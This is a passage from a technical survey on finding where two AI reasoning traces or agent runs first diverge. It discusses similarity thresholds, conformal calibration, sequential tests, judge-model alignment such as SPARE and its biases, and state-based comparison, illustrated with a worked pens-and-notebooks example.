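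S partly tolerates merged steps because several steps can share a best match. In a test on an English trace about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop, a direct Chinese translation had an S of 0.83. Merging some of the translated steps lowered S to 0.72, while leaving one step out lowered it only to 0.75. A threshold between those two values would reject the harmless merge and accept the omission.

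Because a step's best match can be anywhere in the other trace, the researchers measured order separately, with a soft version of Kendall's τ. This compares the order of every two steps in one trace with the order of their matches in the other. The result is 1 if the order is the same throughout and −1 if it is reversed. Trace A has six pairs of steps. If only each step's best match counted, four pairs would keep their order, one would be reversed and one would share a match, which gives (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5. Starting from trace B gives 0.33, and the average of the two directions is 0.42. The soft version lets each step match several others and weights each match by the cube of its similarity. When the researchers reversed the steps of the Aristotle translation, S stayed high at 0.86 and τ fell to −0.96.

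Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, average τ was between 0.31 and 0.47. A single embedding of each whole response would have hidden most of this variation. Of the pairs in the top quarter by whole-response embedding, 52–67% weren't in the top quarter by S.

#### Where the traces part at different thresholds

Sun and colleagues then applied the first-crossing rule to 31,277 pairs in which one trace was in English and had at least four steps. They call the threshold arbitrary and report results for three values. The table gives the share of diverging pairs that diverge at the first English step. The average position of the divergence, as a fraction of the trace, is in brackets.

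| Benchmark | t = 0.4 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | 44.5% (0.32) | 57.3% (0.21) | 69.8% (0.13) |
| MMLU-ProX | 27.4% (0.38) | 45.1% (0.25) | 65.4% (0.14) |
| StrategyQA | 23.4% (0.50) | 34.8% (0.37) | 53.2% (0.23) |

Both answers are correct in all of these pairs, yet at the strictest threshold more than half of the reported divergences fall on step 1. The benchmarks rank in the same order at each threshold, and the researchers interpret only that order. The size of the differences varies with the threshold. SciBench leads MMLU-ProX by 17.1 percentage points at 0.4 but by only 4.4 at 0.6.

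The thresholds have such a strong effect because they lie in the middle of the scores. The average best match was between 0.49 and 0.56, depending on the step's position in the trace, so the average step of a correct trace fails at a threshold of 0.6. Some of the failing steps do contain an inference that the other trace lacks, but the study doesn't separate them from false alarms. In one SciBench problem, about the original pressure of a gas, the Russian trace begins by listing the given data, while the Hindi trace goes straight to calculating the initial volume. Both arrive at 3.38 atmospheres, but a strict rule that reads the Russian trace from the top may declare a divergence at the list.

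Final steps are also prone to rejection, scoring 0.042 lower on average than middle steps even though the traces end with the same answer. Length explains part of the difference. On StrategyQA, the difference was 0.093 among the shortest third of steps and 0.021 among the longest third. A single threshold may therefore be too strict for short steps, regardless of their content.

#### Other languages, encoders and readers

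Two traces in the same language can also score low. In the control with paraphrased English questions, which used GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.2, the two English traces had an average S between 0.59 and 0.70, depending on the model and benchmark. These scores averaged 0.090 higher than those for pairs with another language. For the English pairs, Sun and colleagues estimated the ceiling from paraphrased sentences, because translating an English sentence into English returns the same sentence.

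They also checked whether the rescaling favoured English. At a raw cosine of 0.60, it raised the score by up to 0.024 more for the English pairs than for the others. Subtracting this bias still left a difference of 0.046 to 0.124. Before generating any paraphrases, they had decided how large the difference must be for two of the benchmarks. Fixing a divergence threshold in advance would similarly stop a researcher from choosing the value that gives the most interesting result.

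A threshold chosen for one encoder may not suit another. The researchers recalculated the scores of the Claude Opus 4.6 traces with two other encoders and estimated new floors and ceilings for each. Average S fell by 0.018 with BGE-M3 and rose by 0.082 with MiniLM, a much smaller encoder. The ranking of the questions changed less, and its correlation with the original ranged from 0.70 to 0.91. A threshold defined as a percentile of the scores should therefore transfer better across encoders than a fixed number.

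Two small studies compared the scores with human judgement. In each, bilingual volunteers read 60 pairs of Claude Opus 4.6 traces and rated the reasoning as the same, partially different or substantially different, without seeing the scores. The ratings correlated with S at 0.37 for English–Chinese and 0.44 for English–Spanish, and with τ at 0.42 and 0.38. The ratings barely correlated with the similarity of whole-response embeddings (−0.07 and 0.03).

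In the English–Spanish study, S had an AUROC of 0.81 for identifying the pairs that most annotators called substantially different. Only 11 pairs were in that group, and the researchers don't propose a threshold from this result. The annotators rated whole traces, so their ratings can't establish the best threshold for a single step.

### Fixed cutoffs in a deployed system

Gupta and colleagues used fixed thresholds for single steps in their study of a documentation assistant. They compared texts by the cosine similarity of their word counts. Two sets of search queries counted as different if the worst-matched pair scored below 0.40, and two blocks of reasoning counted as different if they scored below 0.45. If two runs passed all the single-step tests, they classified the pair by the similarity of the queries over the whole run. A score between 0.40 and 0.85 meant a "subtle wording" difference,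 and a score above 0.85 meant that only the final text differed.

| First difference between the runs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 3,555 | 43.9% |
| Final text only | 1,454 | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 1,374 | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 990 | 12.2% |
| Tools or document collections | 476 | 5.9% |
| Miscellaneous | 243 | 3.0% |
| Total | 8,092 | 100% |

The figure for searches includes the 823 pairs with subtle wording differences, in which no single step clearly diverged. Without them, searches account for 33.8% of the total.

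These untested cutoffs could affect even categories that don't use a similarity score, such as the number of parallel searches. Each pair of runs is classified by the first step that differs, and some reasoning comes before the first search. If the cutoff for reasoning were stricter than 0.45, more pairs would be classified as diverging there, leaving fewer for every later category, including the number of searches.

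Using the worst-matched query also makes the test stricter for steps with more queries. A step where each run makes four searches has four chances to fall below 0.40, compared with one chance when each run makes a single search.

Some differences in reasoning involve no inference. In one pair, the first run's reasoning block contained a note that the user was asking about dispatcher fields and a plan to search the documentation, while the second run had no reasoning block. Empty text shares no words with the first block, so this pair would fail at any cutoff above 0. The tests also failed to catch serious differences before the final text. In 185 of the pairs that differed only in their final text, GPT-4o found contradictory claims about, for example, whether users can reset a production sandbox.

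Embedding studies have used much higher cutoffs. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) treats two partial reasoning chains as the same state if their cosine similarity reaches a cutoff between 0.85 and 0.90. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses 0.85 to decide whether a sentence repeats an earlier one in the same trace. Its researchers tried 21 thresholds between 0 and 1, read 100 traces per dataset and ranked the models by how repetitive they seemed. Thresholds between 0.7 and 0.85 reproduced their ranking best. This is a lenient test, since wrong decisions about individual sentences can cancel out in a ranking of models. These cutoffs also don't apply to word counts or rescaled cosines, because 0.85 means something different on each scale.

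### Calibrating on pairs that agree

A researcher can choose the threshold by running the whole procedure on pairs of traces known to contain the same inferences, then counting how many pairs it wrongly flags as divergent. Counting pairs instead of steps accounts for trace length and dependence between steps.

Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, work out the statistics for a similar rule. Their method, CROP, reads a single trace in which every step has a score for the risk of error. It keeps the steps before the first one whose score exceeds a threshold λ. To choose λ, it uses n traces with labelled errors and counts a failure whenever the kept part contains an error. CROP then takes the largest λ for which

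(1 + number of failures) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For a new trace, the chance that the kept part contains a labelled error is then at most α. This holds if the new trace and the calibration traces are exchangeable, which they are if they come independently from the same model, prompt and kind of problem. The steps within a trace can depend on each other in any way, and the risk scores don't have to be accurate.

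The guarantee covers missed errors but not false alarms, so a threshold that stopped at the first step of every trace would satisfy it. The same argument can bound false alarms instead, because it only requires that a failure at one threshold is still a failure at every higher one. For two traces, the calibration set consists of agreeing pairs, and any alarm counts as a failure. The largest threshold t that satisfies the inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm on a new agreeing pair to α. For α = 5% and 99 calibration pairs, up to four pairs may raise an alarm. With 19 pairs, none may raise one, and with fewer than 19, no threshold satisfies the inequality.

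A calibrated threshold can be far from 0.5, as two of Cheung and colleagues' examples show. In an arithmetic problem, correct steps had risk scores as high as 0.959, and a step that multiplied by 9 one time too many scored 0.997. The calibrated threshold was 0.995. In a GSM8K problem about trading cards, the threshold was 0.156, and the step that failed to subtract eight lost cards scored 0.473. With a threshold of 0.5, the method would have stopped too early in the first problem and kept the mistake in the second. The scoring models may explain part of the difference, since the researchers chose a different one for each task in their main comparisons.

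They also found that a score can separate correct steps from wrong ones well and still work poorly with this rule. At α = 5%, some scores with a higher AUROC kept less of the trace than scores with a lower one. AUROC measures how well a score ranks all steps together, but a single bad score on an early correct step stops the rule. Researchers choosing a similarity score for trace alignment should therefore test it on whole traces as well as on separate pairs of steps.

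Calibration controls an average over traces, so the threshold can be too lenient for some groups of traces. In Cheung and colleagues' tests, the longest traces and those for harder problems tended to have more errors in the kept part than the target allowed on average. Changing the model, prompt or task requires recalibration.

For trace alignment, the hardest part may be finding pairs that agree. Machine-written paraphrases of a trace are easy to produce, but they usually keep the same steps in the same order. Independently written traces vary more, so a threshold set on paraphrases would give them a false alarm rate above α. To calibrate on independently written traces instead, someone has to read both traces in each pair and confirm that they make the same inferences, and few pairs may qualify. Long traces are also likely to contain at least one poorly matched step, which can push the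 calibrated threshold so low that it misses real divergences.

### Waiting for more than one mismatch

Another option is to report a divergence only if several steps in a row fail, and to place it at the first of them. If each matching step has an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of two failures in a row among 19 matching steps is about 4%, compared with 62% for at least one failure. The improvement will be smaller in practice because failures tend to cluster. If one trace checks its work for five steps and the other doesn't, all five may fail even though the traces don't disagree.

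The rule can also miss a short but real divergence. In the example, A4 is the last step, so no second failure can confirm the divergence. If the program compares only wording, the rule can also miss a wrong step in the middle of a trace, since the steps after it may still look alike.

A sequential test is more flexible because it adds up evidence across steps. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026), a computer-vision paper, defines it as a rule that can raise an alarm at any time while keeping the total chance of a false alarm at or below α. *E-valuator* applies such a test to the step scores of AI agents, where a false alarm means flagging a run that would have succeeded.

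A simple version for two traces multiplies likelihood ratios. Suppose a step fails 5% of the time while the traces agree and 60% of the time after they diverge. Each failure multiplies the running product by 0.60/0.05 = 12, and each pass multiplies it by 0.40/0.95 = 0.42. The test raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%. This takes at least two failures, and two are enough even with a pass between them.

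This version reacts slowly to late divergences. Ten passes at the start reduce the product to about 0.0002, and it then takes five failures in a row to reach 20. Resetting the product to 1 whenever it falls below 1 would shorten the delay, but the test would lose its guarantee. The alarm also comes some steps after the divergence, so the program has to look back for the step where the product began to rise.

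### Reporting a range of steps

If the scores can't identify a single step, the procedure can report several candidates. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) does this for failed runs of multi-agent AI systems. Its method returns an unbroken range of steps that contains, with probability 1 − α, the decisive error, which is the earliest one that the system can't recover from.

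A lower cutoff makes the range shorter. For each of n calibration runs with a known error, the method finds the lowest cutoff at which the range still includes that error. It sorts these cutoffs from lowest to highest and uses the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ for new runs. With 99 runs and α = 20%, this is the 80th lowest. The guarantee again requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs.

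The ranges were often too long to be much help. On Who&When, a set of 184 real runs labelled by humans, the best method for a target of 80% removed only 31% of the steps on average. If errors are evenly spread, keeping the first 80% of every run would meet the target without any scores and remove 20%. On MATH problems where Feng and colleagues had inserted errors at random steps, the methods that returned unbroken ranges removed between 15% and 32%. When most errors came early, cutting steps from the end removed up to 71%.

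In a test on GSM8K and MATH, a fine-tuned model picked the exact step 73.1% of the time, while a prompted model did so 11.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. Yet the methods that Feng and colleagues propose, which cut steps from one or both ends, returned ranges of similar length with either model's scores. The length must therefore depend heavily on how the method constructs the ranges.

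A program could estimate a range for the divergence between two traces by applying the first-crossing rule with two thresholds. Setting them requires calibration pairs in which someone has marked the true divergence. The researcher sets the higher threshold so that the rule stops too late in at most 10% of these pairs, and the lower one so that it stops too early in at most 10%. Cheung and colleagues' argument, applied once to each threshold, then implies that the range between the two stopping points contains the true divergence in at least 80% of new pairs. In the example, with the results checked, thresholds of 0.72 and 0.60 would give the range A3 to A4. If the scores separate matching and diverging steps well, the range can shrink to a single step.

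The range may have to begin well before the first obvious mismatch. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step that looks wrong in a trace can result from an earlier mistake, so its method considers a shortlist of steps as well as the one its detector flags. The same problem can arise when comparing two traces. For example, Yamaguchi and colleagues' distilled model reached opposite outcomes from very similar opening sentences. Calibrating the higher threshold on marked divergences allows for such cases, but if they are common, the threshold has to be so high that many ranges will start at step 1.

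## Asking a judge model to match the steps

A single judge model can replace the score table, the alignment algorithm and the threshold. It reads both traces, lists which steps correspond and judges whether they agree. It can interpret A4 in light of the question and the earlier steps, and it can match steps out of order. But its mistakes are harder to predict than those of cosine similarity, and its verdict may change between runs.

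Asking the judge about each pair of steps separately would take about 36,000 calls for two traces of 191 paragraphs each. *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) puts both traces into one prompt and has the model match and judge every step in a single response. With this method, the number of tokens grows with the combined length of the traces rather than the number of pairs.

### One record for each step

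The model receives the question, split into numbered sentences, a reference trace r₁, …, rₘ and the trace to check, o₁, …, oₙ. The instructions cast it as a teacher grading a student's answer against a correct one, and five worked examples show the format. For each step oᵢ, the model writes a record with six parts:

(e, c⁺, o⁺, r⁺, E, y).

Here e is a written explanation. c⁺ contains the relevant sentences of the question, o⁺ contains the other steps of the same trace that the verdict depends on, and r⁺ contains the matching steps of the reference. E lists the types of error, if any, and y is the label, which is +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one.

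The label comes last because a language model generates each token based on the text before it, so the label can take into account the explanation and matches already written. GRACE, by contrast, fixed the alignment before comparing any results and allowed each step at most one match.

In SPARE, a step can match one reference step, one sentence of the question, another step of its own trace, or nothing. It can also match several steps. In one of Rizvi and colleagues' examples, the reference first calculates that Jake has 10 − 4 = 6 candies after giving some away, then 6 + 6 = 12 after buying more. The other trace calculates 10 + 6 − 4 = 12 in one step, so r⁺ has to contain both reference steps. If the reference steps are the larger ones, the model has to read a step together with its neighbours, which it lists in o⁺.

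For MATH problems, the model can choose from seven types of error. One of them, "propagation", marks a step that is wrong because it carries forward an earlier mistake. Users can therefore check whether the first step the model marks as incorrect has this type. If it does, the model has probably missed an earlier mistake.

### The records for pens and notebooks

Suppose trace A is the reference, and the question has one sentence about the purchases (Q1) and one about the discount (Q2). The records below are invented, but they follow SPARE's format.

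| Part of the record | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Same price for the notebooks as in A2 | Combines the pens from A1 with the total from A3 | Takes off 10 dollars, while A4 takes off 10% |
| Question sentences | None | None | Q2 |
| Other steps of B | None | None | B2 |
| Reference steps | A2 | A1, A3 | A4 |
| Error types | None | None | Comprehension, numeric |
| Label | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |

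A program that reads the labels from the start stops at B3 and finds the step matched to it, A4, in the same record. This method handles the crossed links and the merged step, which most of the alignment algorithms failed on.

The model writes records only for trace B, so no record would mention an inference that A makes and B lacks. To find such omissions, the program has to collect the steps of A that no record cites. In this example there are none.

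SPARE can also miss a divergence because its labels reflect whether a step is justified, which is slightly different from whether it matches a step in the other trace. The trace that discounts each item before adding diverges from trace A at once, but the model could justify each of its steps from the question, and SPARE would then report nothing. To find divergences, a researcher could replace the two labels with "same inference", "different inference" and "no counterpart", but Rizvi and colleagues didn't test this.

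### Accuracy and cost

Rizvi and colleagues compared SPARE with sampling-based labelling, which needs no reference trace. A model continues the solution several times from the end of each step, and each step's label depends on whether its continuations reach the right answer. They checked both methods against human labels for 30 GSM8K and 56 MATH solutions, using Llama-3 8B as SPARE's judge.

| | SPARE | Sampling |
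|---|---|---|
| Correct labels on GSM8K | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Correct labels on MATH | 76.2% | 76.4% |
| Average tokens on MATH | 4,591 | 10,569 |
| Average time on MATH | 15.5 s | 40.5 s |

SPARE was about as accurate as the other method and used less than half as many tokens. About 20% of the labelled steps had to be matched to more than one step, and both methods did worse on those. Llama-3 8B is small by current standards, and the researchers expect a larger model to do better.

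SPARE recognised over 80% of the correct steps, and over 80% of the steps it called incorrect were incorrect. Sampling caught more of the incorrect steps but also rejected more correct ones. SPARE's leniency is safer for finding a first divergence, because false alarms do more damage than misses. Even so, if the judge recognised 90% of correct steps and its errors were independent, it would pass five correct steps in a row only 59% of the time.

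The researchers also used SPARE's labels to train reward models, which score the steps of a solution without a reference, and tested these models on ProcessBench. The table gives the percentage of wrong solutions in which the reward model found the first error, and the percentage of correct solutions it accepted.

| Source of the training labels | Solutions or samples | MATH: errors found | MATH: correct accepted | Omni-MATH: errors found | Omni-MATH: correct accepted |
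|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARE, Llama-3 8B | 40,500 | 6.1 | 91.6 | 2.8 | 82.2 |
| SPARE, Qwen2.5 3B | 40,500 | 16.0 | 89.2 | 14.0 | 83.8 |
| Sampling (Math-Shepherd 7B) | 440,000 | 18.0 | 82.0 | 14.2 | 73.0 |
| Humans (Qwen2.5-Math 7B) | 250,000 | 48.0 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 86.1 |

The smaller SPARE model came close to Math-Shepherd with about 9% of the data. But a reward model that never flagged an error would score 0 on solutions with errors and 100 on correct ones, and the Llama model's scores are fairly close to that. The judge's leniency may have carried over into training, although the models also differ in size, base model and amount of data. None of these scores measures how well SPARE itself finds the first error when given a reference.

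### How the matching goes wrong

Rizvi and colleagues give examples of three failures, including one in which the judge ignored the reference. The problem asks for the 100th digit after the decimal point of 6/7, whose digits repeat as 857142. The solution gives the sixth digit as 0, and the judge agreed, even though it listed the reference step containing the repeating digits as a match. So a judge can list the right matching step without properly comparing the two steps.

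In another case, the judge stopped after grading three steps of a five-step solution. A program can easily detect this by checking that every step has a record.

The remaining failure concerns how strictly the judge compares steps. The problem asks how many ways four friends can divide the work for a dinner if two of them cook. The solution being checked begins with four choices for who cooks and three for who cleans. The judge matched this step with the reference's four ways to choose the *first* cook and called it correct. In a sample record elsewhere in the paper, the same step is matched with the reference's sentence about the cleaners and marked incorrect. The verdict can therefore depend on which of several plausible reference steps the judge picks.

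### Asking only whether a difference matters

A judge can answer a narrower question if another method has already found where the two traces differ. Fu and colleagues, who studied routing between a small and a large model, used Qwen2.5-72B to classify differences as neutral or divergent. The judge's prompt contains the text that the two versions share and one sentence from each, with a mark where they start to differ. The judge outputs 1 for divergent and 0 for neutral.

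The prompt's example of a neutral difference is writing that a ratio "is now" 11/25 in one trace and that it "changed" to 11/25 in the other. Two traces count as divergent if one uses integration by parts and the other uses substitution, even though both methods may work. The prompt is therefore better suited to finding a first divergence than SPARE's label, which would accept either method.

Overall, 46% of the differences mattered, and the figure varied little between subjects.

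| Subject | Tokens that differ | Tokens where the difference matters | Share of differences that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 6.8% | 2.8% | 42% |
| Code | 10.3% | 4.7% | 46% |
| Question answering | 20.2% | 9.7% | 48% |

Judging about 815,000 differences took 112 GPU hours, which is roughly two verdicts per second on each GPU. At that rate, a researcher could check many candidate divergences.

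Fu and colleagues tested the judge's verdicts on 17 competition problems that the large model had solved. The small model wrote every token except those where the judge saw a real divergence, which the large model wrote. Together they solved 16 of the problems, with the large model writing only 3% of the tokens. This suggests that the differences the judge dismissed were mostly harmless, at least on these few problems. The test is less informative about harmless differences that the judge called divergent, because those mistakes only make the large model write a few more tokens.

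The prompt would need changes before it could compare two finished traces, because it is written for two sentences that follow the same text. It also instructs the judge to answer 1 if the difference introduces new information. B1 includes the number of notebooks and their price, which A2 leaves out, so a judge that applied this instruction literally could report a divergence between two steps that make the same inference. Finally, the judge gives its answer before its explanation, so the explanation can't influence the answer, but this order is easy to reverse.

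### Comparing a failed run with a successful one

Some researchers give a judge two whole runs, one successful and one failed, and ask what went wrong in the failed one. Such pairs are common. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-5 agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% every time, so it both succeeded and failed on roughly 42% of tasks.

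In *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing a successful run helps a judge model locate and explain a failure. They ran an IBM agent system with three language models on 24 tasks. Thirteen tasks had at least one success and one failure, which gave 26 pairs of successful and failed runs. One tool used GPT-4o to locate and explain the failure from the failed run alone. The other gave GPT-4o both runs and also asked for a short list of their main differences.

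The researchers inspected the results by hand. In 12 pairs, the comparison gave a better location and cause than the single-run explanation did. In the other 14, the two explanations were of similar quality but not necessarily right, since both could be equally vague.

In one of the 12 pairs, the task was to find how many days remained on a Spotify subscription. The single-run tool identified the error as the final-answer component not giving a valid answer. That is little more than a description of the failure. The comparison tool found that another component had rounded the number of days incorrectly.

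This evidence is encouraging but limited. The 26 pairs come from 13 tasks, so they aren't independent, and the researchers judged their own tools. Part of the gain could also come from asking the model to list differences, which makes it do more work before it names a cause.

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses an analyser built on Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare a failed web-browsing run with several successful runs by stronger systems and other trained agents. The analyser looks for the "First Point of Significant Divergence", the earliest step at which the agent's action contradicts the strategy of the successful runs. In a task about where *The Chair* was filmed, this was step 3, when the agent opened the page of a 2007 film with the same title.

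Requiring a contradiction should prevent some false divergences, because an agent can take a different action without contradicting the strategy. Several references should help too, since one of them may have taken the same route as the failed run. When an agent gets stuck in a loop, the analyser uses a program that detects repeated states to mark the step where the loop begins.

Wang and colleagues compared the analyser with human labels for 40 failures, and it chose the same category of failure in 37. This doesn't test their claim that it locates the decisive step with high precision, because an analyser could correctly recognise that an agent got stuck and still be several steps off about where the trouble began.

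Matching the steps of two agent runs may not require a judge if the agents share an environment. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* aligns two runs wherever they visit the same state of a website. Written reasoning has no such states unless a parser can extract them from the text.

### When the order of the traces changes the verdict

The evidence on order effects comes mostly from judges that pick the better of two answers. If such a judge chooses the first answer, it should choose the second when the answers are swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested this on 1,120 pairs of answers. The verdict failed to reverse in 25.3% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama-3 8B, the model used for SPARE's labels.

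The size of the order effect depends on the judge as well as the task. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare summaries in both orders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 verdicts that depended on the order, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908. In 794 of those 908, Haiku chose whichever summary came second.

The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and keep only the verdicts that agree, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does. On a benchmark where one response is clearly better, *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points, because it discarded correct verdicts along with inconsistent ones. So if the verdict on a pair of steps changes with the order, marking the pair as uncertain is better than assuming that the steps match. The procedure can then report a range for the first divergence that includes the uncertain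 pair.

*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trains a simple classifier on the judge's internal activations to avoid some of the second calls. The classifier predicts from a single order whether reversing it would change the verdict. This requires access to the activations, which providers of closed models don't give.

### When the judge favours the reference

Swapping the two traces in SPARE's prompt also swaps their labels. The prompt introduces one trace as the "ground-truth correct" answer and the other as a student's, and these labels may influence the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented labels to answers and found that judges preferred answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to a human, and both over those attributed to a language model or an unknown source. The study didn't use reference traces, but "ground-truth correct" is at least as strong a label as "expert".

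The instructions add to the problem because two of their rules conflict. When a step has no counterpart in the reference, the judge is supposed to look for support in the question, which protects other valid routes. But the instructions also list "no step match" as a type of error. A judge could apply either rule to the trace that discounts the pens first, and under the second rule it would mark a correct step as wrong.

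Running the prompt twice with the roles reversed is a good test. If trace B became the reference, the judge might wrongly accept the ten-dollar discount and call A4 incorrect. Both runs would still stop at A4 and B3, although their verdicts on which trace was right would differ. The second run would also reveal steps of A that have no counterpart in B. Calling the traces "trace 1" and "trace 2" avoids labels that imply one trace is correct, but the judge then has to work out which one is wrong, if that matters.

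### When the judge knows the final answers

If a judge model sees that the final answers differ, it may mistake a harmless difference between the traces for the cause. If the answers agree, it may overlook a difference that matters. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a bias called "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores reasoning errors and considers only whether the result is correct. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) calls flawed reasoning with a correct answer the most critical case. Prompts like the one in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* go further than showing the answers, since they state which run failed and ask what it did wrong.

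Deleting the final answers before the comparison would help, but in the pens-and-notebooks example it would also delete A4 and B3, where the traces diverge. It is safer to hide everything after the two steps being compared, so that the judge assesses each pair without knowing how the traces end. This takes a separate call for each pair, and the judge loses some useful context. Daheim and colleagues asked their models about one step at a time and usually found no improvement, so the extra calls may not help.

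### Formatting and length

Traces from two models often look different even when the reasoning is the same. In *Judging the Judges*, four of five judges preferred responses formatted with headings and lists 73% to 97% of the time, while people preferred them 57% of the time. Removing the formatting from both traces before the comparison is a simple precaution. Letting the judge reason before it answers also helps. Doing so reduced this bias in *Judging the Judges*, and *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made judges more robust to every bias tested, including order and length biases.

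Long traces are harder to handle. SPARE writes a record for every step, so if each record took 100 tokens, a trace of 191 paragraphs would need about 19,000 tokens of output. A judge that stopped after three of five steps is unlikely to get through all 191. Agent logs can be even larger, and Mulian and colleagues mention one of 200 megabytes.

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) uses a judge that reads several complete traces at once, and warns that such a judge may favour long, detailed traces over short, correct ones. A researcher can split long traces into sections, but the sections of the two traces have to correspond. Needleman-Wunsch can use the similarity scores to produce the rough alignment this requires. The judge then only has to read the places where that alignment has a gap or a doubtful match.

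### Agreement between judges and with people

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tests most directly whether judges can locate a failure. It gave several judges 47 failed agent runs, plus 10 successful ones as decoys, and asked for the step where the mistake occurred. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI o3 agreed most often, picking the same step in 21 of the 57 runs. Three judges from different model families all picked the same step in only 3 runs.

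The judges also differed in how readily they reported a mistake. Those based on GPT-6 answered "no mistake" for only one of the 47 failed runs, but they also reported a mistake in 8 of the 10 successful ones. GPT-5.5 and o3 answered "no mistake" for 11 and 13 of the failed runs. Two human annotators were closer to GPT-5.5 and o3. Each reported a mistake in at most one successful run, and they found no mistake in 11 and 7 of the 30 failed runs they read. The annotators gave the same answer for only 15 of those 30 runs, but they agreed with each other more often than with any judge.

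These judges read one run at a time, so a second trace might have helped them, as it did in *AgentFixer*. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on a single judge. Asking the same judge again wouldn't solve the problem. When the researchers asked three times, the GPT-6 judges gave identical answers in 15 and 19 of 20 runs, compared with 6 and 5 for GPT-5.5 and o3, yet the GPT-6 judges were the ones that found mistakes in most of the decoys. Repetition shows how much a verdict varies by chance, but a biased judge can give the same wrong answer every time. A second judge from another model family is a better check. Mixing in a few pairs of agreeing traces as decoys also shows how often each judge raises a false alarm.

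All these precautions use extra tokens. At SPARE's average of 4,591 tokens, running the prompt in both directions takes about 9,200, still slightly less than sampling-based labelling. A third pass brings the total to about 13,800, and three repetitions in each direction bring it to about 27,500. It takes fewer tokens to run the full prompt once and use the extra calls only on the reported pair of steps and the few pairs before it.

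## Telling a harmful divergence from a harmless one

Finding where two traces diverge doesn't show whether the difference matters. The other trace may contain the same inferences in another order, take a different valid route, make an error and correct it, or make an error that decides the answer. The table compares trace A of the pens-and-notebooks example with four alternatives.

| Relation to trace A | The other trace | Final answer |
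|---|---|---|
| Same inferences, different order | Notebooks 20, pens 36, total 56, 10% off leaves 50.40 | 50.40 |
| Different valid route | Discounted pens 32.40, discounted notebooks 18, total 50.40 | 50.40 |
| Error, later corrected | Total 56, a 10% discount leaves 46. Wait, 10% of 56 is 5.60, so it leaves 50.40 | 50.40 |
| Error that decides the answer | Total 56, a 10% discount leaves 46 | 46 |

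An alignment that allows crossed links can handle the reordered trace, but it can't tell the other three apart. The discounted price of the pens has no match in trace A, but neither would an invented price, so the two gaps look alike. The last two traces are identical up to and including the wrong step, so comparing that step with A4 must give the same result for both.

The final answers would separate the harmful divergences from the harmless ones in these four traces, but only because each trace has at most one real divergence. Suppose a trace discounts each item first, then adds 32.40 and 18 to get 51.40 instead of 50.40. Its final answer is wrong, but it first diverges from trace A at the pens step, which is correct, and the mistake comes two steps later.

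### Checking whether the traces rejoin

If two traces differ and then reach the same point, the difference was probably harmless. To check whether they have reached the same point, a researcher has to define a trace's state, meaning the results established so far. For the pens problem, the state can be a set of labelled amounts.

| Trace A | State | Trace B | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Pens 36 | B1 | Notebooks 20 |
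| A2 | Pens 36, notebooks 20 | | |
| A3 | Pens 36, notebooks 20, total 56 | B2 | Pens 36, notebooks 20, total 56 |
| A4 | The same, and 50.40 to pay | B3 | The same, and 46 to pay |

The traces begin in different states, reach the same state at A3 and B2, and diverge at the discount. A program that compares states finds the right step even though the prices come in a different order and B2 combines two steps.

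*Where Did It Go Wrong?* can compare states exactly because its researchers built the websites the agents use. Each site runs on a model that records the agent's position, such as the page, search and filters, and the product details the agent has revealed. The model generates every page from this record, so nobody has to infer the state from screenshots.

The bifurcation point is the last state the two runs share. If a failing run opens an irrelevant page and then returns to a state on the successful run's path, the bifurcation point comes after the detour. Using the first different action instead would mean attributing the failure to the detour.

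The study sorts bifurcations by what the two runs do next. On a "wrong branch", they take different actions and neither finishes the task. For most agents, the usual mistake was opening the wrong item page (33–79% of these cases), but GUI-Owl, a small specialist model, went wrong by filtering in 31% of its cases. In a "premature commit", the failing run finishes while the successful one continues. Searches made up 10–16% of the steps that small models skipped this way, compared with 1–3% for the two strongest agents.

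In a "delayed commit", the successful run finishes and the failing one carries on. For OpenAI's agent, 64% of these extra actions were opening item pages and 32% were searches. Looking at one more page isn't a mistake in itself, so the error that made the run fail probably happened later. The point where the runs diverge can therefore come before the error, even when it is located exactly.

The recorded state also describes the website rather than the agent. Two agents on the same page may act differently because one read something misleading earlier. Reasoning traces have the same problem, since a model that writes 46 and then corrects it still has 46 in its context and could use it again.

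In prose, the result also depends on what counts as part of the state. The trace that discounts each item first never calculates the full price of 56, so its full set of amounts never matches trace A's. The two traces rejoin only if the state includes just what the rest of the problem needs, which at the end is the amount to pay. But a state that includes less will match more often by coincidence. If the full price were 100 dollars, either discount would leave 90, and the traces would rejoin despite the faulty reasoning.

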